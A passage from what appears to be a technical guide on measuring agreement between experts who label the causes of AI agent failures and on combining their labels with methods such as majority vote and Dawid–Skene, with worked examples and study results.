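As one category becomes more dominant, kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0. AC1 in effect assumes that experts who nearly always give the same answer seldom guess. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) describes AC1 as the alternative most robust to the prevalence problem, but two experts who write "planner" on every form without opening a trace would get an AC1 of 1. Alpha is undefined for the same labels, since D_o and D_e are both 0. This seems the better result, because nobody can tell from labels that never vary whether the experts looked at the traces.

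A study of customer-service agents shows how much the choice of coefficient can matter. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague separately labelled 120 episodes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail tasks. One question was whether the agent had followed company policy. In the first round they agreed on 65.0% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.317 and an AC1 of 0.315. They then met once, decided to judge only the state at the end of the conversation, and independently labelled all 120 episodes again. Raw agreement rose to 74.2% and AC1 to 0.595, while kappa fell slightly to 0.306.

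The meeting improved agreement as measured by AC1 but not as measured by kappa. The second-round counts, which can be worked out from the published figures, explain the difference. Both annotators called 76 episodes compliant, both found a violation in 13, and they disagreed on 31. AC1 is fairly high because they agreed on so many compliant episodes. Kappa is low because they agreed on only 13 of the 44 episodes in which at least one of them saw a violation. Alpha for these counts would be about 0.29.

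The new criterion did not count mistakes that the agent later corrected, so many episodes moved to "compliant" and matches on that label became more common. Kappa or alpha is therefore more informative for anyone looking for violations. Im had decided before the study to report both kappa and AC1. With only one of them, readers would have had trouble noticing the problem.

### How different are two labels?

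So far, two labels have either matched or not. Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. Each pair of labels c and k gets a squared distance δ², and

D_o = (1/n) Σ o_ck δ²_ck,

D_e = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ n_c n_k δ²_ck,

where o_ck is the entry in the coincidence table, n_c and n_k are the numbers of times the experts used each label, n is the total number of labels, and the sums run over all ordered pairs of labels. With δ² equal to 0 for a match and 1 for anything else, this gives the simple version above.

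The choice of distance can change alpha a great deal. Krippendorff's example with five categories gives 0.743 if the labels are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers. Most of the observers' mistakes were near misses, which the last two versions count as small.

Decisive steps are numbered, so disagreement about them can be measured with squared differences, but this can make alpha high even when the experts never pick the same step. Suppose Ada picks steps 2, 10, 18 and 26 in four runs and Ben picks steps 3, 11, 19 and 27. If only an exact match counts as agreement, alpha is 0. With squared differences, D_o is 1 and D_e is about 183, so alpha is 0.99.

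Neither figure is obviously right. If step 11 repeats the failed tool call at step 10, Ada and Ben have found the same problem. But in the museum run, step 1 belongs to the planner and step 2 to the search agent, and the two need different repairs. Squared differences can also mislead because D_e compares step numbers from different runs, so a few long runs can make any two labels on the same run look close.

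Artstein and Poesio found that alpha for the same annotations can depend on where positions are counted from. Their annotators marked the passage in a dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. When the researchers counted from the start of the dialogue, alpha for where the passages began was 0.998. When they counted from the word itself, alpha was 0.167 for where the passages began and 0.122 for where they ended. The annotators always chose passages close to the word, so any two choices seemed to agree on the scale of a whole dialogue.

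For failure attribution, a sensible distance depends on what developers would do with the labels. Two steps could count as the same if they belong to the same component and would lead to the same repair. The team should choose the rule before it sees the labels, because otherwise it can keep trying distances until alpha looks good.

Experts who may name several causes need a distance between sets. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed one that gives credit for overlap. For sets A and B,

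MASI distance = 1 − J × M,

where J is the number of causes in both sets divided by the number in either. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap in some other way, and 0 if they share nothing. The distance takes the place of δ² in the formulas above.

In the museum run, Ada flagged steps 1 to 3, Ben flagged steps 2 and 3, and Cora flagged only step 3. Ada and Ben share two of three steps, which gives an overlap of 2/3. Because Ada's set contains Ben's, this overlap is multiplied by another 2/3, so their distance is 1 − 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.56. The distance is 0.67 between Ben and Cora and 0.78 between Ada and Cora. If only identical sets counted as agreement, all three distances would be 1.

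Anyone who reports a MASI figure should include the formula, because published versions differ. Artstein and Poesio print one that multiplies two distances instead of two similarities, which would give Ada and Ben a distance of only 0.11.

In one study, 18 annotators tried to mark every mention of the same object in a dialogue, and hardly anyone found them all. Agreement was 0.480 under a coefficient that required annotators to mark identical sets of mentions. Alpha with partial credit for overlapping sets was between 0.642 and 0.691, depending on the formula for overlap. Experts who list the causes of an AI failure will often miss one too, so a similar gap between the two coefficients is likely.

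### Thresholds and confidence intervals

Krippendorff's usual advice is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and to discard anything lower. These thresholds are conventions, though many projects quote them as if they had been calculated. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff first offered the lower limit in "highly tentative and cautious" terms, and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale, on which 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". Chen and colleagues' first-round alpha of 0.64 for the decisive step would be substantial on that scale, but it is below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667.

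It is better to base the limit for alpha on the consequences of a wrong label. A team that uses cause labels to decide which component to inspect first can accept a modest alpha, since the inspection will expose a bad label. A regulator who compares failure causes across companies has no such check and needs a higher alpha. Any limit is meaningful only for a stated distance function, as the dialogue study shows.

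Alpha also depends on which failures happen to be in the sample. With ten failures, one changed label moved alpha from −0.06 to 0.63. A team should therefore report a confidence interval, a range that shows how far alpha might move with a different sample. Hayes and Krippendorff compute one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing at random from the data and recomputing alpha. In their example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.760, and the middle 95% of 10,000 recomputed values ran from 0.708 to 0.808. They estimated a probability of about 95% that the true value was below 0.800 and about 1% that it was below 0.700.

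If several runs come from the same task, resampling should draw whole tasks rather than individual runs, because related runs tend to fail in the same way. Im did this when comparing automatic evaluators.

The intervals can be wide even in careful work. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), two physicians separately classified 46 answers in which an AI system had departed from the experts' consensus. With six categories, kappa was 0.667, with an interval from 0.510 to 0.833, which is too wide to show whether the labels were poor or good. Merging the six categories into three levels of severity raised kappa to 0.802, with an interval from 0.687 to 0.962. Kappa rose only because the merger removed distinctions on which the physicians had differed. Merging is reasonable if the team only needs to know severity.

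### The requirement to work independently

All of this assumes that the experts labelled separately. Before discussing any coefficient, Hayes and Krippendorff say the labels must come from "different observers working independently of each other". In Krippendorff's guide to a text-analysis program, *Intercoder agreement with Atlas.ti*, "independently working coders" likewise apply written instructions to the same material. According to Artstein and Poesio, if annotators discuss their judgments and then vote, or consult each other when the instructions don't cover a case, their labels can't be used to measure whether others would reproduce them.

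Krippendorff's alpha needs blind labels, which are assigned without seeing the other experts' answers. A team can collect these in a first round, before the experts see any totals or discuss the cases. If the second expert can see the first expert's column in a shared spreadsheet, the team can still calculate alpha, but it no longer measures agreement between independent judgments.

Experts who work independently can still give statistically related labels. Two good experts who read the same trace will often give the same label because the evidence in the trace supports it, and alpha is meant to detect this agreement. Requiring experts to work independently rules out the possibility that their labels match because one saw the other's.

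Blind labelling does not remove every influence. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the purpose of the research well, so outsiders given the same written instructions might not reproduce their labels. If Ada, Ben and Cora have complained about planners together for years on the same team, their blind labels may match for that reason.

### How copying raises alpha

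A simple model shows how much damage visible labels can do. Ada labels each failure first, and Ben sees the label. With probability c, the copying rate, Ben repeats it. Otherwise, Ben judges the failure as if Ada's label were hidden. In this model, c is the same for every failure, and both experts use the categories in the same proportions.

A copied label never disagrees with the original. A fresh label disagrees as often as before, so the observed disagreement falls on average to

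D_o′ = c × 0 + (1 − c) × D_o = (1 − c) D_o.

Copying leaves the label frequencies as they were, so D_e stays the same. Since D_o / D_e = 1 − alpha, the new value is

alpha′ = 1 − (1 − c) D_o / D_e = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − alpha).

If the blind alpha is 0.40 and Ben copies half the time, alpha rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. Under Krippendorff's limits, labels that the team should have discarded now permit tentative conclusions. Yet the team has learned less than it would have if Ben had labeled every failure blind, because half the failures never got a second opinion.

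| Blind alpha | c = 0.25 | c = 0.50 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first row is the most worrying because it shows that when two experts cannot tell the causes apart at all, alpha equals the copying rate. An alpha of 0.70 from exposed labels could come from experts with a blind alpha of 0.70 who never copy, experts with a blind alpha of 0.40 who copy half the time, or experts who cannot tell the causes apart and copy 70% of the time. To distinguish these cases, the team needs some blind labels for comparison so that it can estimate the copying rate, c.

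Real copying is unlikely to be spread so evenly, because Ben has most reason to follow Ada on the difficult failures, which are also the ones where they would have disagreed. Suppose half the failures are difficult, and without copying the two would disagree on 40% of those and on none of the easy ones, for an overall disagreement of 0.20. If Ben copies half of all labels at random, disagreement drops to 0.10. If Ben copies on every difficult failure and no easy one, Ben still copies half the labels, but disagreement drops to zero and alpha is 1, so the formula understates the inflation.

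A third expert slightly reduces the effect of copying. If Ben and Cora each independently copy Ada half the time, alpha among the three rises from 0.40 when blind to 0.65. Ben and Cora still disagree in most of the cases where they would have disagreed without copying, because copying makes them match only when both copy.

Replacing alpha with AC1 or kappa does not prevent copying from inflating the result. Like alpha, both can be written as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to a number that depends only on how often the annotators use each category, so under the same assumptions copying raises them by the same formula. Gwet offers ways to estimate the uncertainty of AC1 without assuming that raters are independent. These methods measure how much the coefficient would vary from sample to sample, so an estimate based on copied labels can be precise and still too high.

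### Agreement is not correctness

Even a high alpha from properly blind labels does not show that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio note that two witnesses may share a prejudice and both be wrong. If Ada and Ben both believe that a planner is to blame whenever a web page is out of date, they will agree on every such failure, including those where the planner chose the only page available.

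Models can be extremely consistent in this way. Im had a language model judge each of 2,160 episodes twice, and the two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. The judge matched tau2-bench's own scoring, which compares the final database with a reference answer, on only 56.2% of episodes. That scoring also has faults, but it matched the human annotators' final labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in about 82% of cases, compared with 58% for the judge. In the labelled sample, the annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had made a change that policy forbade, and the judge passed all 11.

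Labels can also be mostly correct when alpha is low. If 95% of failures really come from the planner, Artstein and Poesio calculate that two people who assign "planner" at random 95% of the time will both be right on at least 85.7% of the failures. Their alpha would be about 0, and their labels would be of no use for finding the other 5%.

Disagreement sets an upper limit on accuracy if each failure has one correct label. Where Ada and Ben differ, at most one of them is right, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 1 − D_o/2. In the first example they differed on two of the ten failures, so their average accuracy was at most 90%. Disagreement doesn't set a lower limit, because they could both have been wrong on the other eight.

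## Estimating the true label from independent experts

Krippendorff's alpha measures how consistently Ada, Ben and Cora label failures, but when they disagree about a run, the team still has to decide which label to record. The methods for choosing that label assume blind labels and treat the correct label as a latent truth, which nobody observes and which must be estimated from the experts' labels.

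### Majority vote

Majority vote records the label that most experts chose. Suppose a failure has two possible causes, and three experts are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

With five such experts, the figure rises to 94.2%, because the others usually outvote anyone who makes a mistake.

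When there are two possible causes and each expert is wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single expert. If each expert is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and the majority of five 31.7%. The Marquis de Condorcet derived this result for juries in the eighteenth century. With more than two causes, the most common label can be right even if each expert is right less than half the time, as long as the wrong labels are spread over different causes.

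### Giving better experts more weight

Majority vote counts all experts equally, which wastes information if one of them is much better than the others. Suppose the planner and the search agent cause failures equally often. Ada is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cora 60%. Ada blames the planner for a failure, while Ben and Cora blame the search agent. The probability of these three labels is

0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the planner is at fault,

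0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the search agent is.

The odds are 4 to 1 in favour of Ada's answer. Over many failures, the majority of these three experts would be right 79.2% of the time, and Ada alone 90%.

A weighted vote gives the best answer if each expert's vote counts for ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the expert's accuracy. Ada's vote then counts for 2.20 and Ben's for 0.41, so it would take six experts like Ben to outvote Ada.

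To set these weights, the team must know how accurate each expert is. If it already knows the causes of some failures, it can count each expert's mistakes on them. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes setting the weights this way as the optimal rule, and the Dawid–Skene model as an approximation for teams without known answers.

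### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answer. Their model estimates each case's true label and each annotator's error rates together. It has two sets of unknown numbers:

- The class frequency πₖ is the share of failures that cause k is really responsible for.
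- The confusion matrix of expert j holds the probabilities θⱼ(l | k) that this expert writes label l when the true cause is k. Each row belongs to one true cause and adds up to 1.

A confusion matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure. Cora might recognise nearly every planner failure but also blame the planner for half of the search agent's failures. In that case, a "planner" label from Cora is weak evidence and a "search agent" label is strong evidence.

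The model assumes conditional independence, which means that once the true cause is fixed, one expert's label says nothing about another's. The probability of several labels is then the product of their separate probabilities. If yᵢⱼ is expert j's label for failure i, the likelihood of the whole set of labels is

L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k).

The formula sums over every possible cause k because the true cause is unknown. An expert who skipped a failure contributes no factor for that failure.

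The team wants the frequencies and matrices that maximise L. It knows neither the true causes nor the experts' error rates, so expectation–maximisation (EM) starts with a guess about the causes, usually the majority vote. EM estimates the error rates from that guess, uses them to work out the probable causes, and keeps alternating between the two calculations.

The maximisation step treats the current probabilities of the causes, qᵢ(k), as fractional counts:

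πₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(k),

θⱼ(l | k) = Σ qᵢ(k) over failures that j labelled l / Σ qᵢ(k) over all failures that j labelled,

where N is the number of failures. The expectation step then updates the probabilities of the causes:

qᵢ(k) ∝ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k),

scaled so that they add up to 1 for each failure. No round of the two steps lowers the likelihood, and the procedure stops when the numbers hardly change. Dawid and Skene's abstract calls it "slow but sure", although it can settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

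### Twenty failures, step by step

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cora label 20 failures without seeing each other's labels, each choosing either the planner or the search agent as the cause. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the majority chooses the planner for half the failures in each row of this table and the search agent for the other half.

| Pattern of labels | Failures |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 |
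| Cora alone differs | 4 |
| Ben alone differs | 4 |
| Ada alone differs | 2 |

EM starts from the majority vote, which assigns 10 failures to the planner and 10 to the search agent, so both class frequencies are 0.5. For each cause, Ada matches the majority on 9 of the 10 failures, and Ben and Cora each match it on 8. Ada's first confusion matrix therefore has 0.9 on the diagonal, and Ben's and Cora's have 0.8.

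Now take the failure where Ada blames the search agent and the other two blame the planner. The expectation step compares

planner: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032,

search agent: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.018.

The probability that the search agent is the true label is 0.018 / 0.050 = 0.36. The majority label is still more probable, but Ada's label no longer counts as certainly wrong. In the same step, the majority label gets a probability of 0.99 for failures where all three experts agree and 0.90 for those where only Ben or only Cora differs.

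The next maximisation step recounts the errors using these probabilities. Ada's estimated accuracy barely changes, at 0.893, while Ben's and Cora's each fall to 0.761. The probability that Ada is right about the disputed failure then rises to 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52 in successive rounds, so the fourth round overturns the majority vote. That probability eventually settles at 0.72, with an estimated accuracy of 0.95 for Ada and 0.72 each for Ben and Cora.

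The algorithm estimates that Ada is the best expert only from how often the experts agree. She agrees with each colleague on 14 failures, while Ben and Cora agree with each other on only 12.

The estimate is also fragile. If Ada, instead of Ben, had been the odd one out on just two of the 20 failures, one for each cause, their figures would swap. Ben would get 0.95 and Ada 0.72, so the model would identify Ben as the star instead of Ada.

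### Solutions that fit equally well

The same 20 failures have a second solution with equal likelihood, in which the two causes are swapped. Every true planner failure becomes a search-agent failure, and Ada's accuracy becomes 0.05 instead of 0.95. This is called label switching, and the experts' labels alone can't rule it out.

Starting from the majority vote usually avoids the problem. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) expect a flip mainly when more than half the labels are wrong, and such labels would be of little use anyway. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues instead used a few cases with known answers, such as five per category, to match the estimated categories to the real ones.

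The number of experts also matters. With two experts and two causes, the model has five unknowns, but only three of the four label-pair shares in the data are free to vary, so many different solutions fit perfectly. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene with only two annotators, both language models, and constrained the estimates with 400 human labels and a prior assumption that the annotators were usually right.

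With three experts and two causes, there are seven free shares and seven unknowns. This is just enough to find a solution, with no spare shares to check the assumptions. The model fitted the 20 failures perfectly, but it would often do so even if conditional independence were false.

### GLAD, MACE and hierarchical models

Dawid–Skene treats all failures with the same true cause as equally hard. GLAD, short for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties", adds a difficulty for each case. As Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, set it out, expert i labels case j correctly with probability

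1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ)),

where αᵢ is the expert's ability and 1/βⱼ is the difficulty of the case. An expert with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 but only 62% when β is 0.25. A mistake on a hard failure therefore lowers the expert's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one.

GLAD has no confusion matrix and spreads wrong labels evenly over the other categories. It also can't describe a failure that misleads most competent experts, because as difficulty grows, the probability of a correct label falls towards 50% but never below it for anyone with positive ability. Wullschleger and colleagues tested alternatives from the theory of school examinations that subtract difficulty from ability, so the probability can fall below 50% when a case is hard enough.

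MACE, or Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is designed for careless annotators. It assumes that an annotator gives the true label with probability θ and otherwise ignores the case and picks each label at their own habitual rate. With nine categories, this requires nine numbers per annotator, compared with 72 for a confusion matrix.

Paun and colleagues demonstrate this with Phrase Detectives, a game in which players label how phrases refer to things in a text. One self-confessed spammer chose the same common category almost every time, and MACE gave this player a credibility of 0. The spammer's labels also had little effect in Dawid–Skene, because the rows of the player's confusion matrix were nearly identical. A label that is equally likely under every true cause multiplies each probability by the same factor, which cancels out.

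Bayesian versions of these models add prior assumptions about the unknown numbers. The simplest prior works like adding a few imaginary labels to the real ones. Suppose a form has three causes and Ben has labelled only one verifier failure, wrongly. The raw estimate of his probability of recognising a verifier failure is 0. If the team adds 2 imaginary correct labels and 0.5 of a label for each of the two wrong causes, the estimate becomes 2 / 4 = 0.5.

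A hierarchical model estimates the prior for each annotator's error rates from the other annotators. An annotator's estimated rates start close to the group's and move toward their own record as they label more items. This helps most in a large crowd where many people contribute only occasionally. With only three experts, there is little data on how much experts in general differ, so the team still largely has to choose the prior itself.

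### How the methods compare

In 2018, Paun and colleagues compared six models with majority vote on four sets of labels for language tasks. In one set, annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 800 pairs, with ten labels per pair. Majority vote was right on 90% of the pairs, Dawid–Skene on 92%, and MACE and hierarchical Dawid–Skene on 93%. On two smaller sets, where the annotators were mostly very good, the models were no more accurate than majority vote, or only barely more.

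The gain was larger on Phrase Detectives, which mixes skilled players with many poor ones. Accuracy was 88% for majority vote, 94% for Dawid–Skene and 93% for MACE. Majority vote did worst on the rarer categories. On average across the four categories, it found 63% of the items in each, compared with 87% for Dawid–Skene. The hierarchical version reached only 89% accuracy, probably because it assumed one population of players when there were two.

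Wullschleger and colleagues published a newer comparison in November 2026. They ran the methods on six datasets with known answers and measured each method's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of the true labels it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Categories | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
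| Look-alike animals | 15 | 5 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.823 |
| Music genres | 10 | 4 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Sentence pairs | 2 | 10 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.922 |
| Everyday images, many labels | 10 | 51 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Everyday images, few labels | 10 | 3 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.911 |

Of these four methods, Dawid–Skene did best on the animals, where people mix up particular pairs of species and a confusion matrix can capture that. The simpler MACE and GLAD did better on the music, where the 44 annotators gave an average of 67 labels each, fewer than the 90 free entries in a confusion matrix for ten genres. The researchers' own models, which combine difficulty with confusion matrices, were among the most consistent, but their lead over the next-best method was small.

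In the last row, each item has three labels, as it would from a panel of three experts, and Dawid–Skene is slightly worse than majority vote. Other results with so few labels are mixed. When Ueda and colleagues kept only two labels per sentence pair, Dawid–Skene was right on 75.7% of pairs and majority vote on 76.9%. With five labels, Dawid–Skene was right on 89.9% and majority vote on 84.5%. On their other three datasets, Dawid–Skene was ahead even with two labels. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) also describes confusion-matrix models as effective with three or fewer labels, though it notes that majority vote is still the most common method in practice.

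A newer approach uses one pretrained model for every dataset instead of fitting a new model to each. In *Towards a Foundation Model for Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network, CrowdFM, on a large collection of simulated labels. On 22 real datasets, it matched or surpassed methods fitted to each dataset separately. CrowdFM could suit teams with few cases, provided their experts' mistakes resemble the simulated ones.

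None of these comparisons used failure labels, and most of the annotators were not experts. The results show which conditions favour each method, but the museum team can't use them to estimate how many points it would gain.

### How far to believe the probabilities

Dawid–Skene gives each cause a probability, which could help a team decide which failures to check again. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such probabilities are calibrated, using 39 datasets with human labels. If a method is calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

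Dawid–Skene, GLAD and CrowdFM were all overconfident, with average gaps between confidence and accuracy of 13.6, 13.7 and 12.5 percentage points. Majority vote, with the share of votes as its confidence, was underconfident by an average of 12.0 points. For example, a two-to-one vote gives a confidence of 67%, but if the three experts are each right 80% of the time, a two-to-one majority is also right 80% of the time.

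Singer and colleagues also prove that the optimal weighted vote is perfectly calibrated if its model of the annotators is true. Real annotators presumably depart from that model in several ways. For instance, if they share some of their mistakes, Dawid–Skene counts the same evidence more than once and its estimates become overconfident.

If a team knows the answers to some cases, it can correct for this with temperature scaling. The team raises every probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to 1, and picks the T that best fits the known answers. With T = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91. In the study, this reduced Dawid–Skene's gap from 13.6 points to 5.9.

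### Too many categories and too few failures

Three experts who each label every failure provide more labels per person than a typical crowd, in which hundreds of people may each label a handful of items. If Ada, Ben and Cora each label 184 runs, the size of Who&When, that is plenty of data to estimate how often each expert confuses two causes.

When the list of categories is long, 552 labels are far too few to estimate the model. With the nine categories of Barke and colleagues, each expert's confusion matrix has 9 × 8 = 72 free entries, so three matrices and the class frequencies make 224 unknowns. If one category accounts for 3% of failures, each expert's row for that category has to be estimated from about six runs. Most entries in the row will be zero, and without a prior, a zero means that the expert can never make that mistake. A single zero can then rule out a cause whatever the other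 experts say.

GLAD has a similar problem because it must estimate a separate difficulty value for each failure from only three labels. Paun and colleagues found the Phrase Detectives dataset too sparse for any of their models with item difficulty, even though its median item had seven labels.

Rare causes also bring the class frequencies into play. Suppose the verifier causes 5% of failures and the planner the other 95%, and two experts, each right 80% of the time for either cause, both blame the verifier. The odds are

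(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 0.84,

so the model still blames the planner, against both experts. This is correct if the numbers are. But a team that estimated the 5% from a handful of failures should read the trace again before it overrules a unanimous panel.

The team can reduce the number of unknowns by merging categories or by giving each expert a single accuracy for all causes. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) notes that the single-accuracy version of Dawid–Skene, called "one-coin", is easier to estimate. However, this version cannot capture Cora's tendency to confuse two particular causes.

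### Step labels and several causes

Decisive steps don't fit a confusion matrix. Step 3 of the museum run has nothing in common with step 3 of another run, so step numbers aren't categories that an expert could recognise or confuse across runs. One remedy is to replace each step label with the component that acted at that step, then combine the component labels.

The one-coin model can also handle steps directly if the team assumes that a wrong label is equally likely to fall on any other step in the run. In the earlier example, Ada, with an accuracy of 0.9, disagrees with Ben and Cora, who each have an accuracy of 0.6. If the run has m wrong steps and one right one, the odds in favour of Ben and Cora's answer are m / 4. With one wrong step, Ada is ahead by 4 to 1, as before. In a run of 33 steps, m is 32 and the pair is ahead by 8 to 1, because two people are unlikely to pick the same wrong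 step by accident.

The assumption favors the pair. Most of the 33 steps will look harmless to every expert, while several mistaken experts may choose the same step because it has a dramatic error message. If only four wrong steps are plausible, the odds are even.

A failure with several true causes violates the assumption that each case has one label. The team can instead have every expert judge each step separately, as in MP-Bench. Each expert's confusion matrix then needs only two numbers: how often the expert flags a real mistake and how often they flag a correct step.

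MP-Bench has about 6,500 steps, which is enough to estimate such numbers well. However, steps in the same run are related, so the 6,500 steps carry less information than 6,500 separate failures would. The model would also treat an expert with strict standards as someone who often makes mistakes.

### When a shared misconception looks like accuracy

More data cannot correct an error that most of the experts share. Suppose that in 20 of 100 failures, the search agent misread an out-of-date page. Ada and Ben always blame the planner when a page is out of date, so they mislabel all 20. They label the other 80 correctly, and Cora labels all 100 correctly.

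Ada and Ben agree every time. Dawid–Skene can explain that only by treating their shared answer as the truth, so it estimates their accuracy at 100% and Cora's at 80%. In fact, Cora is 100% accurate and the other two are 80% accurate. Majority vote gives the same wrong labels for the 20 failures, but it doesn't rate Cora as the weakest expert. Dawid–Skene would also give Cora's label less weight in later disagreements, even when Cora had noticed something the others missed.

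Ada and Ben's errors are conditionally dependent, even though neither has seen the other's labels. The team could discover this by planting misreadings of old pages in test runs, because Ada and Ben would both mislabel them.

### When majority vote is the better choice

Majority vote is hard to improve on for a panel of three good experts. When two causes are equally common and each expert is equally accurate on both, one expert who is right 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) exactly balances two who disagree with that expert and are each right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1), because 3 × 3 = 9. So if all three are right between 75% and 90% of the time, even perfectly known weights would not improve on the majority. Weights estimated from a few dozen failures could easily make the labels less accurate.

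Majority vote is therefore the sensible default when a few similarly qualified experts label a modest number of failures using many categories. Anyone can also check the result by counting the votes. If all three experts name different causes, as in the museum run, there is no majority, and the team should look at the trace again instead of using a model to break the tie.

Dawid–Skene is worth using when annotators differ widely in skill, when each has labelled many cases in every category, or when some are language models with consistent labelling tendencies. It can also help when the labels will be used to train a judge. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), one type of classifier scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher when trained on Dawid–Skene labels than on majority labels, though the votes were simulated.

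A team that records majority labels can still fit the model to learn about its experts. If the estimates suggest that Cora often writes "search agent" for planner failures, the team can read a few of those traces to see whether Cora is making a mistake or the form is unclear.

### Experts as voters

All of these methods, including majority vote as Condorcet analysed it, assume that each item has one true label, which experts report with some error. *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit* (2021), which describes a software library of aggregation methods, states that its methods for categories assume "only one correct objective label per task". For subjective opinions, it recommends methods based on pairwise comparisons instead.

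Social choice theory instead studies how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. If Cora blames the verifier because Cora thinks verifiers should check a second source, that label expresses a preference and has no error rate, since there is no fact for it to get wrong. Dawid–Skene would still treat Cora's repeated disagreement as low accuracy and give Cora's votes less weight. Wullschleger and colleagues acknowledge that their own models may also underrate annotators with valid minority views.

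Counting first choices can also misrepresent what a group wants. Suppose ten experts vote on which component to repair. Four choose the planner, three the search agent and three the verifier, so the planner wins. But if the other six all rank the planner last, it would lose a head-to-head vote against either alternative 6 to 4. The team can't detect this from the labels because the label form had no field for a second choice.

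Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They treat labelling, including the choice of which labels to use and which sources to trust, as a collective decision in which people other than the annotators have a stake. For the museum system, those people could include the visitors who were told the wrong price. Better estimates of the experts' error rates would not give them a say.

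The objection is weak for factual questions, such as which page the search agent opened, so the team can list those separately on the form and combine the answers with majority vote or Dawid–Skene. Before labelling begins, the team should decide whether a verifier has to consult a second source, together with the people responsible for the system and some of those who rely on it.

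## Anchoring: what one visible label does to the next expert

Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model both treat each expert's label as a separate judgment. That assumption may not hold if Ben opens the museum trace and sees that Ada has already labeled it "planner, step 1". He may read the trace with the planner in mind, or simply agree with her. Anchoring occurs when a value or label seen earlier influences a later judgment more than it warrants as evidence.

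Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, noticed that people often estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial value, and usually adjust it too little. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

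### When following a colleague is reasonable

The number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, so any shift in people's estimates toward it was a mistake. But Ada has read the trace and is often right, so Ben should give Ada's label some weight, though it is hard to say how much.

Suppose only the planner and the search agent could have caused a failure. After reading the trace alone, Ben is 70% sure that it was the search agent, which is odds of 7 to 3. Ada is right 80% of the time for either cause, so a "planner" label from Ada multiplies the odds in favour of the planner by 4. The combined odds are

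planner : search agent = 3 × 4 : 7 = 12 : 7,

which makes the planner 63% probable. Ben should switch. If Ben had been 90% sure of the search agent, the odds would have been 4 to 9 and Ben should have kept the original answer. Switching in that case would be anchoring.

The calculation assumes that Ben's confidence is accurate and that the two experts make mistakes independently. If they tend to make some of the same mistakes, Ada's label adds less evidence than the factor of 4.

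### How to test for anchoring

A team can measure the pull with test runs in which it planted the error and therefore knows the cause. Ben labels a random third of the runs blind, a third with a correct label in view and a third with a wrong one. If Ben is right with probability r after seeing a correct label and w after seeing a wrong one, and the person who normally supplies the labels is right with probability a, then

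accuracy of Ben's exposed labels = a × r + (1 − a) × w.

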